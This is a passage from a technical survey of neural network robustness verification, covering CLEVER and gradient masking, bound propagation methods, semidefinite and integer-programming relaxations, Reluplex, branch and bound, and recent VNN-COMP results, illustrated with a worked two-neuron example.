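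Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking is any property of a network, intended or not, that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Goodfellow's example is a staircase function that rounds each input up to the next of 255 levels before the network processes it. The rounding barely changes the predictions but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would then return its maximum score, as if the network were constant.

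With this staircase in front of the two-neuron network, the robust radius at the origin is 127/255, or about 0.498, but CLEVER would return 5. CLEVER requires a function without jumps, which rules out the staircase. But Goodfellow showed that replacing each jump with a very steep ramp meets this requirement, and nearly every sample still misses the ramps, where the gradient is nonzero. Rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when it happens.

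Six months later, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works. A designer can run the network with the staircase in place but compute the gradient as if it were absent, since rounding changes the input so little. They tested this on an ImageNet network with 100 images and found that masking no longer raised the score. For the class the network ranked second, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with pixel values reduced to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

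The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the staircase could remove it, and was worried about users who don't know that masking is present. The corrected score also describes the network without the staircase. In the two-neuron example it would be 0.5, slightly above the true 0.498.

The original CLEVER results support Goodfellow's main point even without masking. For Inception-v3, an undefended ImageNet network, the Carlini–Wagner attack found an example closer than the CLEVER score for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues describe the gaps between the scores and the attack's distances as fairly small. But on a simple CIFAR-10 network, with the second-highest class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the attack's average distance was 0.262. On the other two ImageNet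 networks, the scores were below the attack's distances for at least 96% of images. CLEVER can be useful as a rough estimate, but it does not provide a certified radius.

### When an attack finds nothing

Gradient masking can make an attack fail, which is one reason a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the first one's class probabilities, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack then succeeded on every image they tried. The defence had made gradients vanish in the network's last layer, which turns scores into probabilities, and their attack avoided that layer by using the scores directly. Attacks can also fail because of programming errors, and Cinà and colleagues found five in the attack code they tested.

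Several failed attacks are more convincing than one if they work in different ways. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations on the same technique and tend to fail together, so many failures may add little to the first. It also helps to know how the same attacks perform where the exact distance can be computed. On networks like those of Marro and Lombardi, the combined attacks overshot the true distance so consistently that a simple linear correction predicted it well. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such estimates when a proof would take too much computation, though the estimates have no formal guarantee for any individual input.

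## Finding a lower bound by propagating bounds through the network

An attack can't prove robustness because it tries inputs one at a time, and a proof has to cover every input in the ball. Bound propagation does this by computing, for each neuron, a range that contains its value under every perturbation of size at most ε. It starts with the ranges of the inputs and works through the network to the margin. If the margin's lower bound is positive, no perturbation of that size changes the prediction. Bisection can then find the largest ε for which the lower bound stays positive.

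The ranges may be too wide but never too narrow, at least in exact arithmetic, so the resulting radius is sound.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest version stores two numbers for each neuron, a lower bound l and an upper bound u. An affine layer computes z = Wx + b. To make z as large as possible, take the upper end of each input that has a positive weight and the lower end of each input that has a negative one. If W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, then

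lower bound of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if the input lies between l and u, the output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 lies between −2 and 3, and its ReLU between 0 and 3. Bounding a whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

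Consider again the two-neuron network from the first section, with margin g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the origin, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lets x₁ and x₂ each vary between −ε and ε. The interval calculation has three steps:

1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2ε and 2ε.
2. After the ReLU, both outputs lie between 0 and 2ε.
3. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 2ε − 2ε = 1 − 4ε.

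This is positive when ε is below 1/4, so the certified radius is 1/4, half the true radius of 1/2. The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that the two neurons share their inputs. The third step therefore allows both neurons to output 2ε at once, but the first does so only at (ε, ε), where the second outputs zero.

Interval bounds lose precision even without a ReLU. If x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−ε, ε], the sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which is at most 2ε, but adding their intervals gives an upper bound of 4ε. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so the intervals are often too wide to certify a useful radius unless the network was trained to keep them narrow.

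### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the inputs instead of by constants, which preserves more of the dependence on the inputs. Affine layers add no error, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes, because a linear function of linear functions is still linear. Approximation is needed only at some of the ReLUs.

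Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and a single line describes it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable. Its graph then bends inside the range, so it needs separate lines above and below:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

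The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the tightest valid upper line. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any value from 0 to 1. The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, 0 and z, form a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. A linear program (LP) can use all three sides, while faster methods use only one lower line per neuron.

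The upper line is farthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). The gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, and 5 for a range from −10 to 10. Loose ranges in early layers therefore lead to larger triangles and even looser ranges in later layers.

### Backward substitution

Fast-Lin, introduced by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, uses these lines without running an LP solver. It gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). To bound the margin from below, it works backwards from the output:

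1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with one of its lines. Use the lower line if the output has a positive coefficient, and the upper line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Substitute the affine formula for each ReLU's input and collect the terms. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs x remain, as a linear function A·x + c.

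The minimum of this function over the ball is A·x₀ + c − ε‖A‖, where x₀ is the original input. ‖A‖ is the same norm that divides a linear classifier's score to give the distance to the decision boundary. For an ℓ∞ ball, it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

In the two-neuron example, both ReLU inputs lie between −2ε and 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Both outputs have the coefficient −1 in the margin, so both need the upper line:

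g(x) ≥ 1 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε] = 1 − 2ε − x₁ ≥ 1 − 3ε

The certified radius rises from 1/4 to 1/3 because of the cancellation of x₂, which intervals cannot represent. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At (ε, 0), each neuron outputs ε, but its upper line allows 1.5ε.

The lines depend on l and u, so the method must first bound every hidden neuron using the same procedure, one layer at a time. The computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

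On networks small enough for an exact solver, Fast-Lin's radii were a third to a half of the true radii, but the method was more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, its radii were usually within about 10% of those from LP-based methods. It handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core. For ℓ1 perturbations, Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true radius for every network with n neurons.

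### Choosing the lower slopes

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, which chooses the slope α of each lower line separately. The area between the line αz and the ReLU is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2. This is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. DeepPoly (2019) uses the same idea.

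In tests on 100 images per network with randomly chosen target classes, CROWN's average certified radii were 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, and computing them took at most about twice as long. CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which it bounds with tangents and with lines through the ends of the graph. For other functions with a bend, only the range of allowed slopes changes. For the absolute value, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) allows the lower bounding line to have any slope between −1 and 1.

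The smallest area at each neuron does not always give the best bound on the margin. The original two-neuron example cannot show this, because its margin uses only upper lines. Changing one sign gives a network in which the lower slope matters:

h(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The second ReLU now has a positive coefficient and needs a lower line, α(x₁ − x₂). The bound becomes

h(x) ≥ 1 − ε + (α − ½)x₁ − (α + ½)x₂

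With α = 1, the minimum over the ball is 1 − 3ε, so the certified radius is 1/3. With any α up to 1/2, the minimum is 1 − 2ε, which gives the true radius of 1/2. The range is symmetric around zero, so the area between the line and the ReLU is the same for every α. CROWN's rule breaks the tie with α = 1, the worst possible slope here, whereas Fast-Lin's slope of 1/2 gives the true radius.

α-CROWN, introduced by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, avoids fixed rules by treating the slopes as adjustable parameters. It computes the bound on the margin, finds its gradient with respect to every slope, and changes the slopes to raise the bound. In the example, the bound at α = 1 increases as α falls, so gradient ascent moves α down until it reaches 1/2. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the user can stop the optimisation at any time without losing soundness.

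If the ranges of the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as an LP over the triangles. Xu and colleagues can improve on that LP by also optimising the slopes used to compute those ranges, since narrower ranges produce smaller triangles. Their calculations run in parallel on graphics processors, whereas a standard LP solver does not. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) applies adjustable lines to activation functions other than ReLU, because the best line at one neuron may not give the tightest bound at the output.

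### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes cannot tighten the relaxation itself. In the original two-neuron example, an exact LP over the full triangles still certifies a radius of only 1/3, because at (ε, 0) the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5ε simultaneously.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* measured how much this limit matters on trained networks. It defined a framework of relaxations that treat each neuron separately. The framework covers Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, as well as methods that solve the dual problem, in which a multiplier for each constraint replaces the original variables. The paper proved that for ReLU and several other activation functions, the best dual bound equals the best bound from the relaxation, so switching to the dual does not avoid the limit.

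In the experiment, computing the best bound in this framework meant solving an LP for each end of every hidden neuron's range, and then one for each competing class. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table compares these bounds with those from backward substitution using slopes from a fixed rule, on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust comes from an exact solver with a limit of one hour per image, and is given as a range where the solver ran out of time on some images.

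| Training | ε (ℓ∞) | Certified by backward substitution | Certified by the best single-neuron relaxation | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% to 89.8% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% to 83.8% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% |

For the network with ordinary training, the very large LP computation closed only 8.7 percentage points of a gap of at least 21.6. It also closed only part of the gap for the ten digits mentioned in the first section. On a small convolutional network with ordinary training, their average certified radius rose from 0.015 to 0.019, while an attack changed the prediction at an average distance of 0.053.

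The barrier matters much less for a network trained for certification, because training has already adapted its weights to the relaxation. For other networks, these results suggest that researchers had little to gain from further refining the triangle relaxations of single neurons.

### Adding information the triangle leaves out

The triangle considers only a neuron's total input, z, and ignores the separate inputs that add up to it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of a single neuron by using those inputs as well. The two-neuron example shows how this helps. Since x₁ is at most ε and x₂ is at least −ε,

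ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₂ + ε

By the same reasoning, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ ε − x₂. Adding the two inequalities cancels x₂, so the outputs sum to at most 2ε. Therefore g ≥ 1 − 2ε, and the certified radius is 1/2, which is the true value. On a set of benchmark networks, a fast propagation method based on such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier.

Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several outputs jointly. In the example, a method could derive directly that ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2ε, which again gives 1/2. Choosing which neurons to group is difficult because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or four.

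A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for every actual input but excludes some impossible combinations of neuron outputs that the relaxation still allows. The joint constraint above is a cutting plane because it excludes the point where both neurons output 1.5ε. GCP-CROWN includes cutting planes in bound propagation, so it does not need to pass the whole problem to an LP solver.

The leading verification software now uses these techniques. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool α,β-CROWN placed first of seven. It combines optimised slopes and cutting planes with a search that splits unstable neurons into cases. The ranking is for the whole tool, so it doesn't show how much the cutting planes contributed.

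### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite program, or SDP, captures some of the relationships between neurons without having to list groups of neurons. It starts from three conditions that together are equivalent to y = ReLU(z): y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The third condition contains products, which make the problem hard. The SDP replaces every variable with a vector and every product with a dot product. A fixed unit vector e represents the number 1, and a variable's value is its dot product with e. The original problem is the special case in which all the vectors lie along e. Allowing other directions makes the problem convex, because the table of dot products then only needs to have no negative eigenvalues.

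In the two-neuron example, the SDP allows x₁ to be εe and x₂ to be a perpendicular vector of length ε. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then have value ε but length √2ε. The third condition places each output vector on a sphere whose diameter runs from zero to the neuron's input vector, so the output's value can reach half the sum of the input's value and length, or about 1.21ε. The two outputs then add up to (1 + √2)ε, and no other choice of vectors gives a larger sum. Therefore g ≥ 1 − (1 + √2)ε, and the certified radius is √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

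| Method | Upper bound on the sum of the two outputs | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Source of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4ε | 0.25 | treats the neurons as if they had separate inputs |
| Linear relaxation, including the full LP | 3ε | 0.333 | allows both outputs to be above the ReLU at once |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41ε | 0.414 | allows x₁ and x₂ to point in different directions |
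| Tightened single-neuron or joint constraint | 2ε | 0.5 | none |

An SDP does not always give a better bound than the triangle, which can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron. The greater drawback is computation, because the table of dot products has a row and a column for every input and every neuron. For an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, the table has about 1.65 million entries. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDPs remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, while linear bound propagation can handle millions.

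### Using the expensive method only where needed

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by trying a linear method on every image first and solving an SDP only for the images that remain uncertified. This is safe because a valid proof from any method is enough to certify an image.

On two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons, the SDP certified 88% of the images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but it took an average of 329 minutes per image because it may need a separate run for each of the nine other classes. On the first network, which was trained with an SDP-based method, the linear verifier certified 42% of the images. The SDP then had to run on only the other 58%, and the average fell to 191 minutes. On the second, which was trained to suit the linear verifier, that verifier certified 82%, and the average fell to 59 minutes. The cascade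 still certified 88% on both networks. An attack succeeded on 10% of the images for the first network and 12% for the second, so almost no image remained undecided.

A cascade can also certify more images than its strongest method alone. In one harder test, the SDP certified 22% of the images and the cascade certified 36%, because the SDP solver failed to converge on some images that the linear method could certify.

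Maleki and colleagues also solve the SDP in stages, beginning with fewer constraints and adding the rest only if the proof fails. Staging helped less than it appears to when compared with the full SDP. On the network trained with the SDP-based method, the faster of two staged versions certified 88% of images in 192 minutes per image, while a single SDP with an intermediate set of constraints also certified 88% in 152 minutes. The experiments used a linear verifier from 2018 rather than α-CROWN or its successors, which might have certified many of the remaining images without an SDP.

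### Tighter bounds for ℓ2

Linear relaxation is weaker for ℓ2 perturbations because it encloses a ball in a box, and its linear bounds must hold over the whole box. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

In the two-neuron example, an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around the origin is a disc, and the first layer maps it to a disc of radius √2ε. Linear relaxation replaces the second disc with a square, which bounds the sum of the two outputs by x₁ + √2ε and gives a certified radius of about 0.41. Over the disc itself, the sum is at most x₁ + ε, which gives the true radius of 0.5.

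SDP-CROWN, published in 2025, uses this extra information within bound propagation. It intersects each box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. The two-neuron network suits this method because its first layer maps a disc to a disc. But most weight matrices tilt the ellipsoid, and enclosing the tilted ellipsoid in another axis-aligned one can make it much larger. The method therefore works well mainly on networks trained to limit how fast their outputs can change.

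Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape and optimise the slopes to fit it. This describes the first layer's set of possible values exactly, and the only error in later layers comes from earlier ones. To keep the computation manageable, they use a simpler condition that guarantees the semidefinite one. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without such limits, the method improved certified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

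## Computing the exact minimum by case splitting and integer programming

Linear relaxation loses precision only at unstable ReLUs, and fixing the sign of a ReLU's input makes it stable. Exact methods therefore split the ball into cases by these signs. A network with 300 unstable ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a practical method has to settle many of them at once.

### Why the problem is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. But an algorithm that always found such an input quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

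The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU computes this clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

The output is 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. A formula with n clauses is satisfiable exactly when some choice of truth values makes the n outputs add up to n.

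Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. The component printed in the paper's appendix does not exclude them, because it outputs zero for intermediate values and its permitted range includes zero. This can be fixed by requiring t(x) = 0, where t(x) = x − 2 ReLU(x − ½). This function gives the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so only those two values satisfy the requirement.

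A small change turns the construction into a question about robustness. Let the margin be

g = n − ½ − (sum of the clause outputs) + (sum of the t values)

and start from the input whose coordinates are all ½, where g is positive. A satisfying assignment is at an ℓ∞ distance of ½ from there and has g = −½. If no satisfying assignment exists, g is at least ½ throughout the ball. The reason is that rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 leaves some clause false, and intermediate values raise that clause's output by no more than they raise the t terms. Anyone who could always verify robustness quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

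Approximating the radius is hard for a similar reason. If the network first clips each input to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLUs per input, the robust radius is at most ½ when the formula is satisfiable and infinite when it is not. Even a method guaranteed to come within a factor of a million of the radius would therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Weng and colleagues' limit on approximating ℓ1 radii, described in the previous section, is a result of the same kind.

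These results describe the worst case, and small instances can still be manageable. The 2025 verification competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. According to Kaulen and colleagues, three of the seven tools solved all 100 networks.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues developed the Reluplex algorithm for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers were exploring 45 small networks as a replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier dedicated verification tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

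Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The simplex method starts with values that violate some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex stores each neuron's input and output as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function that relates them. It splits a neuron into two cases only if repeated repairs don't fix the mismatch, and the experiments used a threshold of five repairs.

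The two-neuron network from the first section, with margin g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the idea. A simplified search for an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.6 from the origin could go as follows:

1. All variables start at zero. The margin is zero or below only if the two neurons' outputs add up to at least 1, so the search raises the first output to 1.
2. The first neuron's input is still 0, which contradicts its output. Moving x to (0.6, 0.4) raises that input to 1.
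3. The second neuron's input is now 0.2, so the search raises its output from 0 to 0.2.

All the variables are now consistent, and (0.6, 0.4) is an adversarial example with a margin of −0.2. The search found it without splitting any neuron.

Reluplex took at most 93 seconds on each of eight simple test properties of two ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three of them and reached the four-hour time limit on the other five. Katz and colleagues then proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property, concerning a distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the proof attempts for four more timed out. Katz and colleagues also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table.

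Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits in those 110 hours, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. Splitting about 10% of the neurons often narrowed the ranges enough to make all the others stable.

Reluplex's running time rose steeply with the radius. For one input to one of the networks, it took 6 seconds to prove robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, under 4 minutes at 0.025, and 4 hours at 0.1.

### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

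Mixed-integer programming lets a general-purpose solver organise the cases. The solver minimises a linear or quadratic function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output y, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one binary variable a:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}

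If a = 1, the constraints reduce to y = z with z ≥ 0. If a = 0, they reduce to y = 0 with z ≤ 0. Together the two settings describe the ReLU exactly. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the triangle of the linear relaxation. A stable neuron needs no binary variable.

To find the robust radius, the solver minimises ‖δ‖ subject to these constraints for the input x + δ and the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. For the ℓ∞ norm, it minimises a number s with −s ≤ δᵢ ≤ s for every coordinate i. The bounds l and u must hold over a region that contains the solution, such as the ball around x whose radius is the distance to any known adversarial example.

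The two-neuron network has two binary variables and therefore four cases:

| a₁, a₂ | Where the margin is zero or below | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Smallest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | nowhere, since g = 1 | none | none |
| 1, 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0, 1 | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1, 1 | 2x₁ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The minimum over the four cases is 0.5 in both norms, which is the robust radius.

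Tjeng and colleagues found minimum distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex and verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. They were also the first to determine the exact share of MNIST samples on which a classifier can be fooled at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the samples and proved the classifier robust on the rest.

Much of the speed came from tight values of l and u. Tjeng and colleagues first computed interval bounds, which take little computation, and then solved a linear program only for neurons that were still unstable under those bounds. On one MNIST classifier trained for certification, the average time was 3.5 seconds per image, and the solver did not branch for at least half of the images. When they computed l and u over all valid images instead of the small ball, the average rose to 58 seconds.

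A tighter encoding can also help. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) divide each neuron's inputs into groups and constrain each group's contribution separately. Putting each input in its own group gives the tightest relaxation of a single neuron, but many groups make the program large and slow to solve, so they used an intermediate number. The solver finished 25% more problems within an hour with their encodings than with the standard one.

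### Branch and bound

Integer-programming solvers rely on branch and bound, and the leading neural network verifiers apply the same method with faster bounds. For a fixed radius ε, it works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current region, which at first is the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the region is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for an adversarial example in the region. If one turns up, the network is not robust at ε and the search ends.
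3. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and split the region in two, with the neuron's input at or above zero in one part and at or below zero in the other.
4. Repeat for each part until no region remains.

The method is complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. In the worst case it splits every neuron, and each remaining region is then a linear program. Solving that program either proves that the region contains no adversarial example or finds one.

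In the two-neuron example, let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Two splits remove the error that limits linear relaxation to an ℓ∞ radius of 1/3:

| Region | Margin within the region | Lower bound | At ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | 1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) | 1 − 3ε | −0.35, so split on z₁ |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1 − ReLU(z₂) | 1 − 2ε | 0.1, finished |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1 − z₁ − ReLU(z₂) | 1 − 3ε | −0.35, so split on z₂ |
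| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 − 2ε | 0.1, finished |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 1 − 2x₁ | 1 − 2ε | 0.1, finished |

All three finished regions have the bound 1 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 1/2. Since the margin is zero at (0.5, 0), the robust radius is exactly 1/2. The region with z₁ ≤ 0 needed no second split, so the search finished with three regions instead of four. In a large network, proving the bound for a region early can avoid a very large number of further cases.

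### Carrying the splits into the bounds

A split makes one ReLU linear and also restricts the inputs to part of the ball. Ordinary bound propagation uses the linear ReLU but still minimises over the whole ball. This doesn't loosen the bound in the two-neuron example, because each linear piece reaches its lowest value over the ball inside its own region. In other networks it can make the bound too loose to be useful.

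Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

0.5 − x + 2 ReLU(x)

The margin equals 0.5 + |x|, so it is never below 0.5. In the region x ≥ 0, the ReLU equals x and the margin becomes 0.5 + x. If we minimise this over the whole interval instead of only this region, the split achieves nothing, because the minimum is −0.5 at x = −1, which is outside the region.

β-CROWN, a method from 2021, corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In the region x ≥ 0, it subtracts βx from the margin:

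0.5 + x − βx

Since x ≥ 0 in this region, subtracting βx cannot raise the margin, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the original. With β = 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5, the exact minimum. In the region x ≤ 0, the method adds βx instead, and β = 1 again gives 0.5.

With a single input, one could impose the condition z ≥ 0 by shortening the interval, but for a neuron deep in the network, the condition describes a complicated set of inputs. β-CROWN therefore adds the term −βz when backward substitution reaches that neuron's layer, and carries it back to the inputs. Gradient ascent adjusts the β values together with the slopes of the lower lines, and every nonnegative β gives a valid bound. As with α-CROWN, the calculations suit a graphics processor, which can bound many regions in parallel.

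### Choosing splits and discarding finished parts

The order of the splits affects how many regions the search must examine. A poor choice replaces one unproved region with two that are hardly easier to prove. Lookahead branching tries splitting on several candidate neurons and computes the resulting bounds for each before choosing one. The trials can also produce facts that the search can reuse. For example, if the bounds prove one side of a trial split, the search can fix the neuron to the other side. In 2026, researchers added lookahead to two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and reported consistent speedups and up to 57% more solved instances.

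Another approach is to shrink the regions. A linear lower bound on the margin may be positive in part of a region even if it is negative elsewhere, and the part where it is positive needs no further work. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, use linear constraints of this kind to cut regions down, which also narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons. In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.45, the relaxation gives g ≥ 0.1 − x₁, so only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.1 remain. Recomputing the relaxation on the smaller region and clipping again leads to a proof:

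| Remaining range of x₁ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| −0.45 to 0.45 | −0.35 |
| 0.1 to 0.45 | −0.152 |
| 0.344 to 0.45 | 0.005 |

Clipping proves robustness at 0.45 here without splitting any neuron. Most networks need both clipping and splitting. The α,β-CROWN team, quoted by Kaulen and colleagues, found that clipping more than halved the problem size and running time when they verified the stability of neural network controllers.

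### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition provides the best available evidence of what complete verification can do in practice. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits for one set of instances normally total at most six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

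In 2025, NeuralSAT and PyRAT finished second and third behind α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers that uses each contradiction to identify combinations of neuron states to avoid. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 25 sets of instances:

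| Instances | Networks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 175 of 200 |
| ReluSplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 parameters | 171 of 220 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 125 of 200 |

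The ACAS Xu result shows how much verification tools have improved since Reluplex. Two other tools also solved all 186 instances within the time limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The lower figures understate what the verifier can do on typical images. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the organisers of each set had removed the images that plain bound propagation could certify, so 129 of 200 is a success rate on harder cases. But the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with bound propagation, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks. The transformers had only two or three layers, and the radius was only 1/255 in ℓ∞.

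On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for 29 of the 200 instances. Another tool, NNV, appeared to do better by reporting 190 instances as robust, but 19 of its answers counted as wrong when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in checking the counterexamples.

In the 2026 competition, whose results came out in July, α,β-CROWN again placed first, this time among 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A newcomer, vibecheck, came second, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Its developers created vibecheck in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. A deliberately simple entry that ran an attack and then bound propagation, without splitting, finished ninth.

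The 2026 competition also introduced a more expressive language for properties, which can relate several networks or several runs of one network. By comparing two runs, users can state that no input is sensitive to small changes, instead of checking one input at a time. Katz and colleagues had been able to prove such a property only for small networks, because comparing two runs doubles the number of ReLUs and the property covers a much larger set of inputs.

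### What complete verifiers can settle

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances. Some of those instances allowed changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The ReluSplitter instances use existing networks rewritten so that stable neurons became unstable while the outputs stayed the same, and this made the properties harder to verify.

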